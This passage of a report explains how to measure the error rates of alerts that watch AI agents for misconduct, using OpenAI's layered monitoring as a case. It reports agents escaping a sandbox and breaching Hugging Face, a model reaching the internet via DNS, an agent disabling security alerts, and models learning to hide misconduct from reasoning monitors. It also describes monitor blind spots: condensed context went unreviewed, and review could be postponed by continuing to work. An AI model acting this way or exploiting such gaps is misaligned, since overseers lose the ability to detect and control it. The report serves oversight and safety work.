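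Such tests measure the detection rate only for changes like the ones introduced. An alert on the refusal rate may detect every artificial rise in refusals and still miss a chatbot that has begun to flatter its users. The operator can fix that gap by adding flattery to the test and to the list of scores, but can only add failures that someone has thought of. The false-alarm rate is less affected by this problem because measuring it requires only normal data.

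There is some direct evidence that performance on artificial cases can be misleading. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) trained detectors using synthetic anomalies. The detectors always performed well, and usually perfectly, on known and synthetic anomalies, but they could perform poorly on new kinds, even ones not designed to evade detection. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) supports a narrower use of synthetic anomalies. It finds that they often lead to the same choice between image detectors as real ones would. But it does not assume that synthetic anomalies resemble real ones, which are too rare for their distribution to be known. An artificial test may therefore help an operator choose the better of two alerts without showing how many real failures either would detect.

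Testing is hardest when the unwanted behaviour depends on what a model is trying to do. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. One common substitute is to train a model to give wrong answers whenever a user is called Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model has probably learned a reflex and is not trying to make Alice believe anything. Another is to ask a model to play a deceptive character, but it may then only be following instructions. A detector could flag both substitutes and still miss a model that deceives people for its own ends, or it could catch that model and rightly ignore the substitutes.

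An operator can make an introduced-change test more demanding by holding back some kinds of change while designing the alert. If there are eight kinds, the operator could build the alert using five and test it on the other three. A separate team could also invent the test changes without telling the people who chose the scores. A high detection rate on unfamiliar changes is better evidence than a high rate on familiar ones, but the test changes still come from people's guesses about how the model might fail.

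## Measuring an alert while it is in use

Tests run before an alert is in use depend on bad cases that someone has collected or invented. Once the alert is in use, reviewers read real cases, and their verdicts give the operator new evidence about the alert's error rates.

### What reviewed alerts show

In the earlier example, an AI agent completed a million runs and the alert fired on 1,430 of them. If reviewers read every alert and confirm 80 as bad, the measured precision is 5.6%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 6.9%. Nearly all the runs are normal, so the reviewers can also calculate the realised false-alarm rate by dividing the 1,350 false alerts by a million, which gives 0.135%. A few dozen undiscovered bad runs would barely change this rate.

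A team with less time can read 200 alerts chosen at random. If 11 are true, the estimated precision is 5.5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 10%. Reading the 200 highest-scoring alerts would find about 58 bad runs, but that 29% would be a poor estimate of precision for the other 1,230 alerts.

Reviewers cannot calculate the detection rate from reviewed alerts alone, because these don't include the bad runs that the alert missed. With 80 confirmed alerts, the detection rate is 99% if the alert missed one bad run and 8% if it missed 920.

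OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that safeguards which block a model's actions limit what the company can learn about how the model would have acted without them. Similarly, if an alert pauses an agent halfway through a task, reviewers may never find out whether the agent would have done harm, so they need a definition of a bad run that they can apply to what happened before the pause.

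### Random review of runs without alerts

To estimate the misses, reviewers have to read some of the runs that raised no alert. Suppose they read a random 5% of a million such runs (50,000) and find two bad ones. They read one run in 20, so the alert missed an estimated 2 × 20, or about 40, bad runs. With 80 confirmed alerts, the estimated detection rate is 80/(80 + 40), or 67%.

Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The chance of finding two or more bad runs would be 2.5% if such samples contained 0.24 on average, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be 2.5% if they contained 7.2. Multiplying both limits by 20 gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 145 missed runs, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 94%. With the 20 misses assumed in the earlier example, a 5% sample would contain two or more of them about a quarter of the time.

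The interval narrows as reviewers find more bad runs in the sample. Finding about 15 would reduce the margin to roughly half the estimate, but at two per million runs that takes 7.5 million runs, during which the model and its users may change. Reviewing the sample also takes much longer than reviewing the alerts. At five minutes each, 50,000 reviews take almost 4,200 hours, compared with 119 hours for the 1,430 alerts.

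The operator can spend those hours better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Each bad run found then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the bad runs found

In the example, about 21,400 runs have a z between 2 and 3, including 17 of the 20 bad runs that the alert missed. If reviewers read half of these 21,400 runs, they will find about eight bad ones, and each counts as two because only half the runs were read. If they also read 1% of the 977,000 runs with a z below 2, the total is about 20,500 reviews instead of 50,000.

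This design gives a good estimate of what a lower threshold would catch, but it is weak at detecting bad behaviour that does not raise the score. Even if the 1% sample contained no bad runs, there could still be about 300 missed bad runs among those with low scores. Only a large random sample of low-scoring runs can rule that out, which is a reason to have a language model read the sample first.

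### Errors by reviewers

Even a small rate of mistaken verdicts can greatly inflate the estimate of missed runs. If a reviewer, human or machine, wrongly calls 0.1% of normal runs bad, the 50,000 sampled runs will produce about 50 false positives in addition to the two runs correctly called bad, and the estimate will rise from 40 missed runs to 1,040. Carefully rereading those 52 runs takes little work and removes most of the error.

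Rereading only the runs judged bad does not find the bad runs that the first reviewer cleared. These errors do not change the detection rate if reviewers recognise the same share of bad runs with and without an alert. But bad runs that raised no alert are probably harder to recognise. If reviewers recognise 90% of the bad runs that raised alerts and 50% of those that did not, the 80 confirmed alerts and 40 known misses mean there were about 89 bad runs with alerts and 80 without. The detection rate then falls from 67% to 53%.

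Mistakes also distort precision. If reviewers confirm 90% of the 80 true alerts and 5% of the 1,350 false ones, they report about 140 true alerts, a precision of 9.8% instead of 5.6%. An operator who knows both error rates can correct this:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of bad cases that reviewers call bad, and f is the share of normal cases they call bad. With the figures above, (9.8% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) gives back 5.6%.

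The operator can measure s and f by adding unmarked cases with known answers to the queue. Mixing alerts with randomly chosen unflagged runs, without labelling either, also stops reviewers from treating the alert itself as evidence.

### Reliability diagrams

Some alerts come with a stated probability that they are true. The operator can check these probabilities against the reviews with a *reliability diagram*. The operator groups alerts with similar stated probabilities, then plots each group's average probability on the horizontal axis and the share that proved true on the vertical axis. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the stated probabilities are too high.

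A z-score alert does not include a probability, but the operator can derive one from past reviews. The table groups the 1,430 alerts in the example by z-score.

| z-score | Alerts | Bad runs | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.5 | 1,134 | 17 | 1.5% |
| 3.5 to 3.9 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Above 3.9 | 96 | 48 | 50% |

The operator can use these shares as predictions for the next month's alerts and plot the shares found in the new reviews against them. If bad runs have become half as common and nothing else has changed, the three observed shares fall to about 0.8%, 3.9% and 33%. All the points then lie below the diagonal, and the prior correction described earlier moves them back onto it. If only one point has moved, the score may have changed. Logarithmic axes help because the 1.5% and 0.8% points would be almost indistinguishable on linear ones.

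The diagram can mislead when reviewers do not choose cases at random. Suppose a system labels 1,000 alerts "30% likely". In 200 of them the agent had access to outside systems, so the team reviews all 200 and confirms 120. It reviews a random 80 of the other 800 and confirms 16. Pooling the reviews gives 136 of 280, or 49%, which makes the stated 30% look far too low. But each of the 80 represents ten alerts, so the weighted share is (120 + 160)/1,000, or 28%, with a margin of about 7 points either way, which is close to the stated 30%.

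Reviewer error also distorts the diagram. With the error rates above, reviewers would report 6.3% of the lowest group as true instead of 1.5%, but 47.5% of the highest group instead of 50%. An operator who mistook this for a fault in the probabilities would quadruple the lowest one.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

Published evidence from live monitoring is scarce. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 of the 78 sources on monitoring approaches or tools contained no formal evaluation, and the evidence on generative AI consisted largely of vendor claims and other material outside academic journals.

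OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a post of 29 October, describes one system in daily use. The system watches OpenAI's own AI agents for conduct such as deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of tests. Its alarms come from probes and language models, not z-scores, but OpenAI faces the same choice between missed cases and false alarms. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes four layers:

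- Layer 0 consists of probes that read the model's internal activity.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment.
- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

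OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms. The company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag.

That sample shows how many cases the probes miss, as judged by the later layers, so a bad run that the Layer 1 model also clears still counts as normal. NDTV Profit reports that two workloads skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1: frontier reinforcement learning, which trains OpenAI's most capable models, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The 5% sample gives no information about these workloads, where the misses that matter are Layer 1's. OpenAI's post lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the system. These audits could measure Layer 1's misses, but the press accounts give no results from them.

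Diario TI notes that the post gives no numerical detection rates. None of the reports in Diario TI, NDTV Profit and Business Today gives a false-alarm rate, and the performance figures they do include come from OpenAI.

### A replayed incident and a live one

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been running its misconduct monitors on those evaluations. When it later replayed the recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*,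 the company believes its staff would have had time to step in well before the models reached outside services.

Detecting a known incident in a replay is weaker evidence than detecting an unseen one. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what the agents had done, so the test resembles setting a threshold and measuring its accuracy on the same data. Live agents might also notice the monitor and change their methods, which the recorded agents could not do.

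OpenAI's alert may have described the escape accurately, but its timing is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system raises similar alerts when no agent has escaped. A system that paged staff at random, once an hour on average, would have a 39% chance of paging them in the 30 minutes after any given moment, and would almost certainly page them within 30 hours.

An alert in September gives better evidence because it concerned a live event rather than a planned test. During a training run, a model used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to get online from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning. This shows that detection, human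 review and response all worked in one case, but it does not give a detection rate, because the company's account would not include a breach that nobody noticed.

### Traffic that the monitor never scores

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic the system was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor ignored the points at which an agent condenses its earlier context. They also found that the monitor started a review only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

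Random review of unflagged runs would not have found this problem, because reviewers sample only runs that have a score. If 10% of runs bypass the monitor and bad runs are equally common among them, a measured detection rate of 67% means a true rate of about 60%. The true rate is even lower if agents that misbehave are more likely to bypass the monitor. The operator therefore has to compare the number of scored runs with an independent log of all runs.

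In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools. Outsiders may eventually be able to check such statements. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims one by one, including whether its monitors cover every internal setting and would detect a rogue agent. monika_j and Hobbhahn have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

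### Alert volume and reviewers' capacity

Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI lets only alerts from frontier training page staff at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic reach people only during working hours, and paging for internal Codex use is off. An alert raised on a Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday, however quickly the monitor worked. OpenAI says it is developing a safeguard that pauses the activity that triggered a critical alert if nobody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes. Each false critical alert that nobody dismissed in time would then interrupt legitimate work.

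Delays grow sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose alerts arrive independently and each review takes five minutes. If reviews fill half of one person's time, a new alert waits 2.5 minutes on average before the review starts. At 90% the wait is 22.5 minutes, and at 98% it is about two hours. Alerts on related runs tend to arrive in clusters, which makes the waits longer.

An operator can test directly whether a long queue affects the quality of reviews by slipping known bad cases into it. OpenAI's restrictions on paging show that false alarms are a burden, but they do not measure this effect, and Axelsson's evidence on distrusted alarms came from other industries. If reviewers recognise 36 of 40 planted cases on quiet days and 28 of 40 on busy ones, the difference has a z-score of 2.3, which is enough to justify another test with more cases.

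Raising the threshold is the easiest way to shorten a queue, and it improves the usual statistics. In the example, moving the threshold from 3 to 3.5 cuts the alerts from 1,430 to 296 and raises precision from 5.6% to 21%, but it also raises the number of missed bad runs from 20 to 37. Reviewers no longer see those 17 additional runs among the alerts, and a 5% sample of unflagged runs would catch only about one of them, so the loss could go unnoticed for months. Under the rule for weighing misses against false alarms, it may even be better to lower the threshold.

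If reviewers cannot read every alert, they can keep the threshold at 3, read all 296 alerts above 3.5 and read a random one in five of the rest. That takes 523 reviews, or about 44 hours instead of 119. They find only about three of the 17 bad runs among the alerts between 3 and 3.5, but they can estimate the total from the sample. The people who set the budget can then see roughly how many bad runs are missed because there are too few reviewers.

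### Rechecking the rates after a change

A new model version, a new grader or a different mix of users can change the actual false-alarm rate. Estimating that rate to within roughly half its value takes 15 false alarms, or about 11,000 normal runs. This is quick when traffic is heavy, since an agent that completes a million runs a month reaches that number in about eight hours. The detection rate takes much longer to check on live traffic, so the operator also has to repeat some of the tests done before the alert went into use.

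OpenAI suggests comparing models on the same fixed set of past conversations, so that changes in users or tasks do not affect the comparison. For agents, another language model has to imitate the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal to the agent that the setting is artificial. Such a comparison therefore complements live reviews but cannot replace them.

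A change of grader needs its own check even if the monitored model stays the same. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more cases when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on two sister models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. An operator who replaces a grader should expect to revise the instructions as well as the threshold. The operator can also run both graders on the same traffic for a while and review the cases on which they disagree.

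Training can also weaken an alert. OpenAI has observed that when a model earns less reward for reasoning that reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. The alert count would then fall while the behaviour continued. OpenAI therefore keeps training samples that trigger a monitor and leaves their reward unchanged.

If the recheck finds that the false-alarm rate is well above the nominal rate, the operator can set a new threshold from fresh normal cases, or rebuild the baseline if the change is understood and meant to last. A sudden drop in alerts also needs an explanation. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat service Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. An operator can catch such a failure by regularly triggering a test alert and confirming that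 a person receives it.
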